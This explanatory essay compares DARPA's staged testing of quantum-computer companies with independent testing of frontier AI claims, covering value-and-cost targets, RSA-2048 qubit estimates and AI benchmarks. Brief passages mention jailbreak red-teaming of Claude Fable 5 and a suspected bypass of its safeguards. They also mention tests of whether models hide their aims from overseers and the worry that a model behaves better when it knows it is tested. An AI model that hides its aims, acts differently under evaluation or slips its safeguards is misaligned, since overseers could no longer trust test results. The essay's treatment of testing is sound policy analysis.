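# Staged government testing of contractors' technology claims as a model for frontier AI

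## What independent testing of technology claims is

Independent testing of a technology claim means that someone other than the developer checks what the developer has said about a product. Governments and large buyers use it when they must act on a claim they cannot check themselves, such as when deciding whether to order a new missile, fund a new kind of computer or allow the sale of a powerful AI model. The developer usually knows far more about the product than they do and gains if they believe the claim. The claim can be misleading even if nobody lies, because engineers who have spent years on a design tend to expect it to work, and a company that tests its own product also picks the conditions and decides which results to publish.

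Defense agencies have long faced this problem because they often pay for things that do not yet exist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has reported on the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs every year for more than two decades. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), these programs regularly start from unrealistic business cases, with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests reveal defects, costs rise, schedules slip and the military accepts less than the contractor promised. GAO attributes the optimism to "the acquisition community", the people whose job is to get the weapon bought. A tester therefore has to be independent of the government's program office as well as the contractor.

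### The basic terms

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated specification, or that a stated claim is true. Validation is checking that a system does what its users need in real use. Suppose an army orders a radio that must carry a signal 30 kilometers. Engineers verify the radio by measuring its range on a test field. To validate it, they would have to test whether tired soldiers can set it up in the rain while an enemy jams the signal. A radio that has the required range may still not work for the soldiers under those conditions. Similarly, a tester verifies a quantum computer maker's claim about a chip by checking that the error rate is as low as stated, and validates the machine by checking whether it can compute anything worth its price.

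Weapons testers divide their work into developmental, operational and live-fire testing. Contractors and the government both carry out developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. It includes tests of components and subsystems, and its main purpose is to confirm that the system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the US Air Force tests AI. Only the government carries out operational testing, which comes before full-rate production or deployment. The kind of people who will use the system in service try to accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. For a fighter's new radar, developmental testers might measure the distance at which it detects a known target,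 while operational testers would have squadron pilots fly the aircraft and see whether they find the enemy in time. The government also runs live-fire tests, which show whether a system in its combat configuration survives attack and destroys what it hits.

An independent test team has no financial stake in the result and is outside the developer's chain of command. The US Navy, for example, has a separate Operational Test and Evaluation Force. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, calls the same function "independent verification and validation", or IV&V. IBM (2026) announced in October that it had entered the last stage of DARPA's quantum program, in which independent experts test and measure its hardware, systems engineering and machine designs. It has not yet passed these tests. No company has a finished machine to hand over, so the team has to test parts. Joe Altepeter,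 then the DARPA manager in charge, spoke of evaluating "the components, subsystems, and algorithms" while the companies go on building (DatacenterDynamics, *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase*).

A stage gate is a decision point at which a project must show specified evidence before it gets its next round of money or permission. In the Air Force's traditional process, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Only a system that passes both goes into service. DARPA's quantum program has similar gates. According to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025), by November 6, 2025, the agency had chosen 11 companies to move from a six-month stage, in which they described the computer they meant to build, to a yearlong stage, in which they plan the research needed to build it. Gates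 limit the cost of a wrong test result, because the agency commits the largest sums only after a company has passed the cheaper checks, though they do not make any single test more accurate.

### The Pentagon's system and DARPA's

The Pentagon's system for major weapons combines milestones with a separate testing office. Each program has a test plan that sets out the required performance, the criteria for judging it and the points at which officials decide whether the program continues. The test organizations of the Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the government's tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon testing office) oversees operational testing. By law it must approve every major program's operational test plans, and it reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. Congress created the office in 1983, and the Secretary ordered it to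 shrink in May 2025. A different office, under the Pentagon's chief of research and engineering, oversees developmental testing. The process is slow. GAO found in June 2025 that the Pentagon expected 79 of its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

DARPA began the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. Its target is "utility-scale" operation, at which the value of a machine's computations exceeds its cost. DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024) describes the two earlier efforts that QBI grew out of. Quantum Benchmarking studied what a perfect quantum computer could do that an ordinary computer cannot. Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC) dealt with hardware and whether anyone could build a utility-scale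 machine at all. In QBI, DARPA takes the companies under contract, which it calls "performers", through three stages. It does not rank them against each other, so all of them may pass, or none.

"Our opening position is skepticism," Altepeter said when the initiative began. He promised that DARPA's scientists would hear a company's evidence, repeat the analysis and, if it convinced them, argue for the company's approach elsewhere in the government. The Pentagon tests missiles because it plans to buy them, whereas DARPA is paying to find out whether a company's approach works. A company that submits to the testing gets research money and, if it does well, a credible outside opinion to show others.

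### Quantum computers in brief

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which are physical objects, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, that can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, or about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. But measuring them gives only *n* bits, so the machine can't try every answer and read off the right one. A quantum algorithm has to combine the possibilities so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, including simulating molecules and factoring the large numbers that much of today's encryption relies on, but for many others they know of no useful advantage.

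Qubits are also fragile. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb them, and a useful calculation may need billions of operations in a row. In error correction, engineers spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check these for signs of error without reading the information itself. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit better if they fail rarely enough, but worse if they fail too often. A "fault-tolerant" machine keeps computing correctly even when its parts make errors, and Altepeter doubted whether anyone could ever build one with enough logical qubits.

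Testers have difficulty judging whether a small machine can be scaled up. A company may show a handful of good logical qubits but have no way to wire, cool and control the far larger number a useful machine needs. The obstacles also depend on the hardware. Among the performers DARPA listed in October 2026, IBM builds superconducting circuits, IonQ traps charged atoms, Atom Computing holds neutral atoms in arrays, PsiQuantum works with light and Diraq uses the spins of electrons in silicon. Testers may learn little about one of these machines from a test designed around another, which is one reason to base a target on value and cost rather than the number of qubits.

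### What frontier AI companies claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The paper proposes outside audits, and several of its authors work for organizations that do such testing, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, their description of the problem is hard to dispute. Much of what an outsider would need to know about a model's safety is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. When a company lets outsiders see more, it can heavily influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

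Companies make two kinds of claim about these models. A performance claim is that a system can do something useful, and the company gains from a high score. A safety claim is that a system lacks a dangerous ability, will not behave in a harmful way, or has safeguards that hold. Anthropic made both kinds when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the model had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks. It also reported that outsiders invited to attack the model's safeguards had found no "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past them, in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic added that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

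A developer can make both kinds of claim about the same ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and advertised it as having the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model in the world. It claimed that safeguards in Fable 5, the version for everyone else, prevented users from accessing those skills.

Companies usually state performance claims as numbers. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in November 2026, lists scores on 14 benchmarks, most of them alongside rival companies' scores. On a benchmark made up of freelance projects, the new model scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for the previous version. Such comparisons need care, because a footnote to one of the cybersecurity benchmarks explains that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. Safety claims are more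 often judgments. In its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for novel ones, and that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehavior was low. It also reported seeing no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Such judgments can change even when a model's scores do not. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misbehavior from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

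Governments already have to act on claims like these. On June 12, 2026, days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dispute was over a safety claim. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model to vetted partners, Sobhan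 (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Customers who lost access for more than two weeks had little way to judge which side was right about the safeguards.

Several organizations outside the AI companies now test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies and tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, is the American government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026). Apollo Research specializes in tests for deception, such as whether a model hides its aims from the people overseeing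 it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed before release.

None of these bodies has the standing of the Pentagon testing office or the budget of QBI, but more of both may not be enough. The National Academies committee found that the Air Force's way of testing had worked well for most weapon systems for some 70 years, but that it fails when testers apply it to AI. The committee was considering AI components inside military systems, which engineers must keep retraining as conditions change, so its finding may not fully apply to a general-purpose model that a private company sells to the public. Still, defense testing relies on assumptions about both the technology and the companies. Weapons testers can assume that a radar will not recognize the test range and behave better there, and that its design will stay much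 the same between the test and the field. DARPA can count on companies wanting its money. Anyone who copies part of this system first needs to know whether that part depends on something that frontier AI lacks.

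## Turning a company's promise into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can check the promise "We will build a useful quantum computer," because it gives no date and doesn't say what counts as useful. A machine could be useful to a few physicists without ever earning back its price. DARPA's utility-scale target sets a deadline of 2033 and requires the machine's computations to be worth more than the machine costs. A company that promises to meet this target will be wrong if its machine arrives late or costs more than its computations are worth.

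### Value, cost and a date

DARPA measures value in dollars. In its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers* (2024), it told applicants who asked how it would evaluate "computational value" to describe their own method for quantifying it. It gave a new round of applicants almost the same answer in *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026).

Cost includes building and running the machine, but not research and development. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research, then builds a machine for $600 million that costs $40 million a year to run for ten years. To pass, the machine must produce computations worth more than $1 billion over that decade. It could therefore pass while its maker loses money. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to buy one, since somebody has already paid for the research by then, but an investor would want a different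 test.

The 2033 date came from the pilot program, US2QC. In 2023, DARPA said that US2QC was looking for a way to build a useful quantum computer in less than ten years, and QBI kept that time frame. One applicant asked whether a company that honestly expected to finish in 2036 should exaggerate, apply anyway or stay away. DARPA recommended applying and describing what the company would have achieved by 2033 and what could speed up its work.

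The dollar value of a quantum computation is harder to estimate than a date, because nobody has yet run the computations that DARPA wants to value. *Potential Applications of Quantum Computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2024) offers one method. If a research project now spends a certain average amount on ordinary computing for each problem it solves, and a quantum computer could solve the same problem at least as well, the quantum computation is worth at least that amount. This method leaves out problems that nobody can solve at any price today, which are the main reason for wanting a quantum computer.

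Researchers at the University of Southern California, working for DARPA, estimated that screening materials on an affordable quantum computer before testing them in the laboratory could save about $2 million, or $20 million for a class of materials that switch between conducting and insulating (reported in Baker (2024), *DARPA Benchmarking Delivers Quantum Computing Reality Check*). In a 2025 presentation, Micah Stoutimore, who now runs QBI, put "scientific utility" at more than $10 million and "industrial utility" at more than $1 billion (Stoutimore (2025), *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*). A machine that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would have to carry out many searches like the California team's to pay for itself.

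*How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024) spells out a further condition, that no other method, including an ordinary computer, can do the same job more cheaply. A quantum computer's value can therefore fall suddenly if somebody finds a better algorithm for ordinary computers. DARPA concedes in its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) that for most proposed applications nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary methods. It required applicants only to argue for the value of their machines, not to prove it. So the target is clearly defined, but one of its two quantities, the machine's value, is still a rough estimate.

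### Why DARPA does not count qubits

A number of qubits would be a simpler target, but Joe Altepeter, the program's first manager, explained the problem with such targets in an interview for Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans 'major expansion' of quantum computing push next month*. He warned that someone who judged a space program by the greatest altitude it had reached so far would rate a swindler on a ladder above engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground.

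Qubit counts have the same defect. A company can raise its count by adding qubits that fail so often that error correction adds more errors than it removes, which brings it no closer to a working machine. A rival that spends the year making eight qubits more reliable has no higher count to announce, even if it has solved the harder problem.

Qubit counts are also misleading when the qubits are good but slow. A design from the company Oratomic would need only about 10,000 atomic qubits to break one common type of encryption, so it would have passed if DARPA had set its target at 10,000 qubits. But one cycle of such a machine takes about a millisecond, roughly 1,000 times as long as on a chip, and the machine would take 100 years to break the stronger RSA-2048 encryption, according to QuTech's *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026).

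DARPA's testers examine a company's whole path to a utility-scale machine, rather than tracking incremental improvements in today's machines. They do this in three stages of increasing depth.

### From 200 applications to estimates of size

A target based on value requires a list of valuable things to compute. DARPA started compiling one in 2021 through its Quantum Benchmarking program. DARPA (2024) reported that eight teams collected more than 200 possible applications and turned them into 20 candidate benchmarks. For the second phase, the agency chose problems from chemistry, materials science and nonlinear differential equations, such as those that describe airflow. Three teams studied the applications, and two more, at Rigetti Computing and Zapata Computing, estimated how large a computer each application would need. By September 2024, DARPA had picked about 15 applications to examine,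 including rocket fuels, catalysts, corrosion-resistant coatings and magnetic materials, according to *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Altepeter, 2024).

The researchers looked for reasons to strike applications off the list. "We take 'no' as our assumption and work backwards," Altepeter said in AFCEA's *On Point*. He did not consider any application certain to succeed, but was surprised by how many remained. In June 2024, DARPA judged it plausible that quantum computers would have an advantage in some economically valuable chemistry and materials problems. It could not tell whether they would have one in solving nonlinear differential equations. Baker pointed out that these equations underlie weather and financial forecasting, which people had often presented as prime examples of what quantum computing could do.

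For each application, the teams estimated how many reliable qubits and operations it would need. Altepeter charted the results as pessimistic estimates and optimistic ones that assumed known improvements. Testers can compare a company's design with these figures. If a catalyst problem needs, say, 2,000 reliable qubits and the proposed machine would have 500, the company cannot count the value of solving that problem.

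Testers also need to know whether a machine's answers are right, which is hard to check when no other computer can produce them. *Applications and resource estimates for open system simulation on a quantum computer* (2024) describes one solution, which is to use toy problems with planted answers that the researchers can work out in advance. They make the toy problem as large as the real one, so a machine that can solve the toy problem should be able to solve the real one.

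### One estimate worked through

Altepeter's chart also includes RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. An attacker can break it by finding the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, which has more than 600 digits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem suits testers well. No known method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a reasonable time, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors.

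In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Google researcher Craig Gidney worked out what a quantum computer would need for this task. He used a version of Shor's algorithm, the 1994 method for factoring on a quantum computer. His version needs 1,280 logical qubits to hold the input and another 131 for working memory. The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on how reliable the logical qubit has to be.

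One run of the algorithm lasts about 12 hours, and the machine checks for errors a million times a second. Gidney allows for up to 1,600 logical qubits, so there are about 6.9 × 10¹³ occasions on which one of them could fail. If the chance of failure on each occasion is one in 10¹⁵, the chance that a whole run goes well is

(1 − 10⁻¹⁵)^(6.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 93.3%.

To make a logical qubit that reliable, Gidney needs 2 × (25 + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits, where 25 is the "distance" of the error-correcting code, a measure of how much protection it gives. He can store idle logical qubits more densely, at 430 physical qubits each. The machine also needs a computing area as large as 126 active logical qubits, mainly to prepare special quantum states that it uses up in its most expensive operations. The total is as follows:

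- Input, in dense storage: 1,280 × 430 = 550,400
- Working memory: 131 × 1,352 = 177,112
- Computing area: 126 × 1,352 = 170,352
- All physical qubits: 897,864

Gidney rounds this up to a million to leave some slack. The resource-intensive operations are Toffoli gates, each of which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Factoring the number takes about 6.5 billion of them, spread over an expected 9.2 runs. At 12.07 hours a run, that comes to 4.63 days, or 4.96 days after allowing for runs that errors spoil.

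Gidney's estimate depends on the hardware. He assumes that the qubits sit in a square grid and interact only with their neighbors, that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a round of error checking takes a microsecond. A tester can measure the error rate and the checking time on a small machine today. The estimate thus connects a distant promise to things a company can demonstrate now, although it can't show that a grid of a million qubits will perform as well as a small one.

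### How far the estimates have fallen

Six years earlier, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had estimated that 20 million qubits were needed. Gidney made the same assumptions about the hardware in 2025, so the whole twentyfold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. However, much of the reduction required a longer running time. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6 million for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a much smaller improvement.

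The estimates kept falling in 2026. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) kept Gidney's hardware model and cut the time to 2.7 days by sharing work between parts of the calculation. Gidney had written that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming different hardware. Other researchers did assume different hardware and got much lower counts. The design in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the startup Iceberg Quantum, needs fewer than 100,000 qubits, but some of these have to interact with qubits farther away. Such a machine could be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026).

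Pappalardo and colleagues gave an even lower estimate of 22,593 qubits for their main design. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a company in QBI that makes "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Their estimate assumes that this error, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse, occurs in a qubit about once in 100 years, far less often than anyone has yet measured. If it occurred once an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits.

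| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid, links to neighbors only, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same error rate, longer links |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost none of one kind of error |
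| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as 2019 |

If DARPA had defined success in 2019 as a machine with 20 million qubits, its target would now be at least 20 times too high. Its definition by value still works because it does not specify a machine size. But the test team has to keep its estimates of the size needed current, or it may fail a company whose machine is large enough for the newest algorithms. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) describes such estimates as approximate upper bounds and predicts that they will keep falling, though perhaps by no more than 10 to 100 times for the best-studied scientific problems. Quantum Computing Report (2026) wrote in March that DARPA's testers now have help from Phasecraft, an algorithms company that will estimate how many logical qubits useful applications need.

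### Did the benchmarks come too soon?

Days before DARPA first met QBI's applicants, the industry analyst Bob Sutor asked whether there was any point in quantum benchmarks yet. He compared them to someone looking at the Wright brothers' airplane in 1903 and proposing benchmarks for supersonic flights from New York to London (Sutor (2024), in *Quantum Computing Benchmarks*). Today's machines may be too small for us to learn much from them about the ones we will need, and nobody is sure which applications will be most valuable. But Sutor granted that there must be some value in starting now.

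Altepeter had also compared quantum computing to aviation in the years just after the Wrights' first flight, so the two men agreed that the technology was young. In its announcement, DARPA accepts that checking would be premature if useful machines are decades away, as many scientists predict, but argues that an unexpected approach might produce one much sooner. Checking a design this complex takes years, so the agency wants to do it while the company is still developing the machine.

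I think Sutor's objection works against anyone who extrapolates from the scores of small machines.

DARPA works backward from a valuable problem to the machine it requires. An engineer in 1903 could have roughly calculated the fuel and thrust needed to fly across the Atlantic, long before anyone could build the engine. The figures would have been wrong, as the 2019 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was, but they would have shown which obstacles mattered.

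DARPA's own forecast has since become more optimistic. In September 2024, Altepeter told applicants that the agency considered success by 2033 unlikely. By March 2026, Stoutimore said it "now seems likely" that someone would build a utility-scale machine by 2033, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). His view carries some weight because he has seen confidential evidence from 20 companies, but he also runs the program, and outsiders can't check his reasons. If he is right, a program that had waited until 2030 would have started too late.

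### Exams and paid work for AI models

AI companies make most of their performance claims about models that already exist, so testers can run the model instead of estimating its performance. They still have to decide which tasks to give it.

Many benchmarks are exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, created it. In early 2025 the best model in their own tests scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Exams are cheap to grade and easy for outsiders to repeat. The independent firm Artificial Analysis, for example, ran a revised version on Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 68%. But nobody pays for answers to exam questions, so a high score, somewhat like a high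 altitude, may or may not go with useful ability.

The same two organizations also made the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which is much closer to DARPA's idea of value. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 comes from launch material published by Anthropic, which benefits from a high score.

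Even this index covers only half of DARPA's definition, because the score leaves out cost. A client has to pay for the agent and also for someone to find out which results are good enough. Let *p* be the share of projects the agent does well, *F* the freelancer's fee, *a* the cost of running the agent and *c* the cost of checking its work. If the client hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money when

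*p* × *F* > *a* + *c*.

Suppose the fee is $600, the agent costs $20 and checking costs $60. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client spends $80 per project to save an average of $15 in fees. At 41.3%, the same $80 saves about $248. With these invented costs, the agent becomes worth using at a success rate of about 13%, a threshold that can't be calculated from scores alone. A tester who measured the agent's cost and the checking cost as well as the success rate would have a measure very like utility-scale for AI agents.

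### A government test with planted flaws

DARPA has also tested AI systems itself. In its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew in advance where those flaws were. A system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered the flaw. A repair had to remove the flaw and leave the program working.

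In the final, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code. DARPA announced that together they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung's research arm, won the $4 million first prize.

Planting flaws allowed DARPA to count how many the systems missed. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so a company that advertises the hundreds of flaws its model has found has not given a success rate. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones and be easier to find, but the finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is some evidence that the skill carries over to natural flaws. The contest shows less about any particular frontier model, since the teams combined commercial models with their own conventional security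 tools.

### Which AI claims can have a definite target

The best claims to test are about work that a computer can check, such as finding software flaws or proving theorems. A company might claim, "This model will find 80% of the planted flaws in programs we have never seen, for less than $200 each." That is at least as definite as DARPA's quantum target, and it is easier to test because the tester can run the model now instead of judging plans for a machine that does not exist. But the tester has to keep the programs secret and pay for the runs.

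Claims about paid work that produces a finished product can also be tested against a target, if the tester counts the cost of checking the work. People have to judge the results, so the test will be less exact, and its result will apply only to the kinds of project in the sample. For example, an agent that produces good animations from a written brief may do badly when the client keeps changing the brief.

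"PhD-level intelligence" and "will transform science" do not give a tester a target as they stand, because they name neither a price nor a product that could be compared with anyone else's. A claim that a model makes employees more productive is somewhat easier to test. An employer could give the model to a random half of its staff and compare the two groups, but the result would depend on that workplace and on how people there used the model. When a model advises on strategy or on which research project to choose, it may take years to learn whether it was right, and by then the company will have replaced it. Claims that a model is safe or lacks a dangerous ability are hard to confirm because a tester who finds nothing may not have looked hard enough.

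A target based on value and cost also stays useful as models improve. Benchmarks in this field go out of date within months, since an exam is of little use once every leading model gets nearly all the answers right. But a buyer still needs to know whether a model's work is worth more than it costs, and testers can replace the old projects with harder ones without changing that question.

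## How DARPA's quantum programs move companies through three stages

DARPA has to decide now which companies deserve more testing, although it won't know until 2033 which of them hit its target. It decides in steps, starting with an eight-page application and ending with several years of government tests on the remaining companies' hardware. DARPA pays nothing for an application and up to $300 million per company in the last stage.

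| Step | Usual length | Most DARPA will pay | What the company provides | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Several months | Nothing | An eight-page abstract, then an oral proposal | The company gets a Stage A contract |
| Stage A | 6 months | $1 million | A concept for the complete machine | The concept is plausible |
| Stage B | 12 months | $15 million | A research plan, with its risks and prototypes | The plan is credible enough to test |
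| Stage C | About 36 months | $300 million | Components and prototypes | The company is ready to start building |

### Getting in

DARPA's 2026 call for proposals lists two criteria for the abstract, in order of importance: whether the approach could plausibly lead to a utility-scale computer, and whether the team could build it on the proposed timeline. In 2024, one company asked whether it could attach source code, log data and a video of its machine. DARPA refused, and told applicants to write for readers with deep technical knowledge who might not be experts in their approach.

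Only companies that DARPA invites may make an oral proposal. In 2024, they gave two presentations in one day to government reviewers, who asked questions live. For 2026, DARPA changed the format to a 60-minute talk followed by 120 minutes of questions, and planned to send a list of questions a week ahead. Companies can rehearse the talk, so reviewers probably learn more from the questions. Clear answers count towards the first criterion for proposals, scientific and technical merit. DARPA also judges the budget and the proposal's relevance to its mission, including how the company plans to work with government testers.

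DARPA never names the companies it rejects at this point. Outsiders know roughly how many companies got in but not how many applied, and this may be the program's most selective step.

### Stage A and the scoring tree

A company in Stage A has three months to write a draft report on the complete machine it plans to build. In the fourth month, it presents the draft in person to the government's test team. The team sends comments and then presents its understanding of the design to the company, which can correct any misunderstandings before the team reaches a verdict. The company then submits a revised report. Anthropic had no such exchange in its dispute with the government over Fable 5.

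In Stage A, DARPA pays up to $150,000 for the opening meeting, $500,000 for the design review and $350,000 for the final report. Each payment depends on delivering a report, not on getting a good grade, so a company can admit a weakness without losing its Stage A money. It may still want to hide one if it hopes for a Stage B contract.

Three kinds of specialist review the concept, according to Altepeter's slides for applicants. Physicists study selected technical points in depth, applications experts estimate what the machine's computations would be worth, and systems engineers check whether the whole design is complete and sound. The engineers use a scoring tree with three "roots", which divide into 16 "branches":

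- Physical makeup: components and subsystems, the physical qubits, the ordinary computers that control them, the connections between parts, and models of the noise that causes errors.
- How the machine works: the logical qubits, modes of operation, applications, algorithms and software.
- The company's processes: prototypes, design methods, critical technologies and risks, the research plan, comparisons of alternative designs, and the supply chain.

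The branches divide again into 50 "leaves", each of which gets one of five grades: does not meet, partially meets, meets, exceeds or greatly exceeds the criteria. One leaf under components and subsystems, for example, is a description of the whole machine with a diagram of its parts. The reviewers judge whether the company has supplied enough information and whether the design is good enough for this early stage. A company could get "exceeds" for its qubits but "does not meet" for its supply chain if only one factory in the world makes a part it needs.

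In Altepeter's sample chart, 18 of the 50 leaves concern the company's processes. Testers cannot measure a product that does not exist yet, as they could a finished one, so how the company works is part of their evidence for whether the product will ever exist.

The slides do not set a pass mark. An average of the grades would be a poor one, because a machine with 49 excellent features and one impossible component cannot run. Someone has to judge which low grades would stop a machine from working, and DARPA reserves that judgment for itself. It may invite a Stage A company to negotiate a Stage B contract, but delivering every report on time does not entitle a company to an invitation.

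### Stage B

In Stage B, the company must explain how it will get from today's hardware to the machine it described. It submits a research and development plan, a list of the plan's risks, steps to reduce them, and the prototypes that would show it had succeeded. Reviewers examine dozens of aspects of the plan, from error correction to business economics, Altepeter told Breaking Defense. In the April announcement of the Stage A companies, he wanted to know whether companies could "go the distance" and "not just meet next year's milestones" (DARPA, 2025).

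Suppose a design needs 100 refrigerators full of qubits, joined by optical links that nobody has yet made reliable enough. The company would have to list the links as a risk and propose a prototype that testers could measure, perhaps two linked refrigerators. Stage B includes planning the tests for Stage C, so the company commits to particular prototypes before anyone knows how they will perform. An AI company makes no such commitment if it runs 30 benchmarks and then chooses which 14 to publish.

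Up to $5 million of the Stage B money pays for tasks that every company carries out. The other $10 million pays for Stage C preparations that each company negotiates separately, and DARPA limits it to a share of the company's own spending. The government may test hardware during Stage B but does not have to, so a company can reach the last stage based largely on its documents and its own measurements.

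### Stage C ends before anyone builds the machine

In Stage C, government testers measure the hardware itself. They test components, measure how well major prototypes work as complete systems and evaluate the final design of the full machine. Where it helps, they also work with the company on fitting algorithms to the hardware. Altepeter expected the testers to watch engineers work in the companies' laboratories and to test some components in their own.

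The length of Stage C depends on the company's plan. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and DARPA's team will test several generations of IonQ's computers against the company's technical roadmap (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*). IBM plans to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, Starling, in 2029, so its Stage C tests may cover much of the time it spends building that machine.

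A company passes Stage C when it and DARPA agree that the company has reduced the major risks enough to finalize its design and start manufacturing. When an applicant asked whether the Stage C budget would pay for a utility-scale computer, DARPA answered that it did not expect anyone to build one during the stage. DARPA's role ends after Stage C, and any further government support would come from other agencies.

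Testers in Stage C can verify that a component meets its specification and that a prototype performs as the company claimed, but they cannot validate the utility-scale machine, because nobody can check whether its computations are worth their cost until it is running. Even a perfect result in Stage C is therefore a forecast. A company that finishes at the end of 2029 would have four years to complete the design, raise the money, build the machine and get it working by the end of 2033.

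The $300 million in IonQ's announced agreement is also a ceiling, and everything beyond an initial sum depends on future appropriations and DARPA's decisions. The Pentagon valued the four promotions to Stage C in October 2026 at about $200 million in new funding, an average of $50 million each (*Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026)). Since DARPA pays by milestone, it can stop partway through the stage if the tests go badly.

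### Judging companies against criteria

DARPA told applicants that it evaluates companies against its criteria, "not each other". It does not limit how many companies can use the same kind of hardware. IonQ and Quantinuum trap charged atoms, Atom Computing and QuEra use neutral ones, and all four reached Stage B. New companies have to meet the same standard as established ones.

If ten companies submitted hopeless designs, one of them would still come first in a ranking, but all ten would fail a fixed standard. Public leaderboards for AI models are rankings, so the model at the top may still be too unreliable for a hospital or too dangerous to release.

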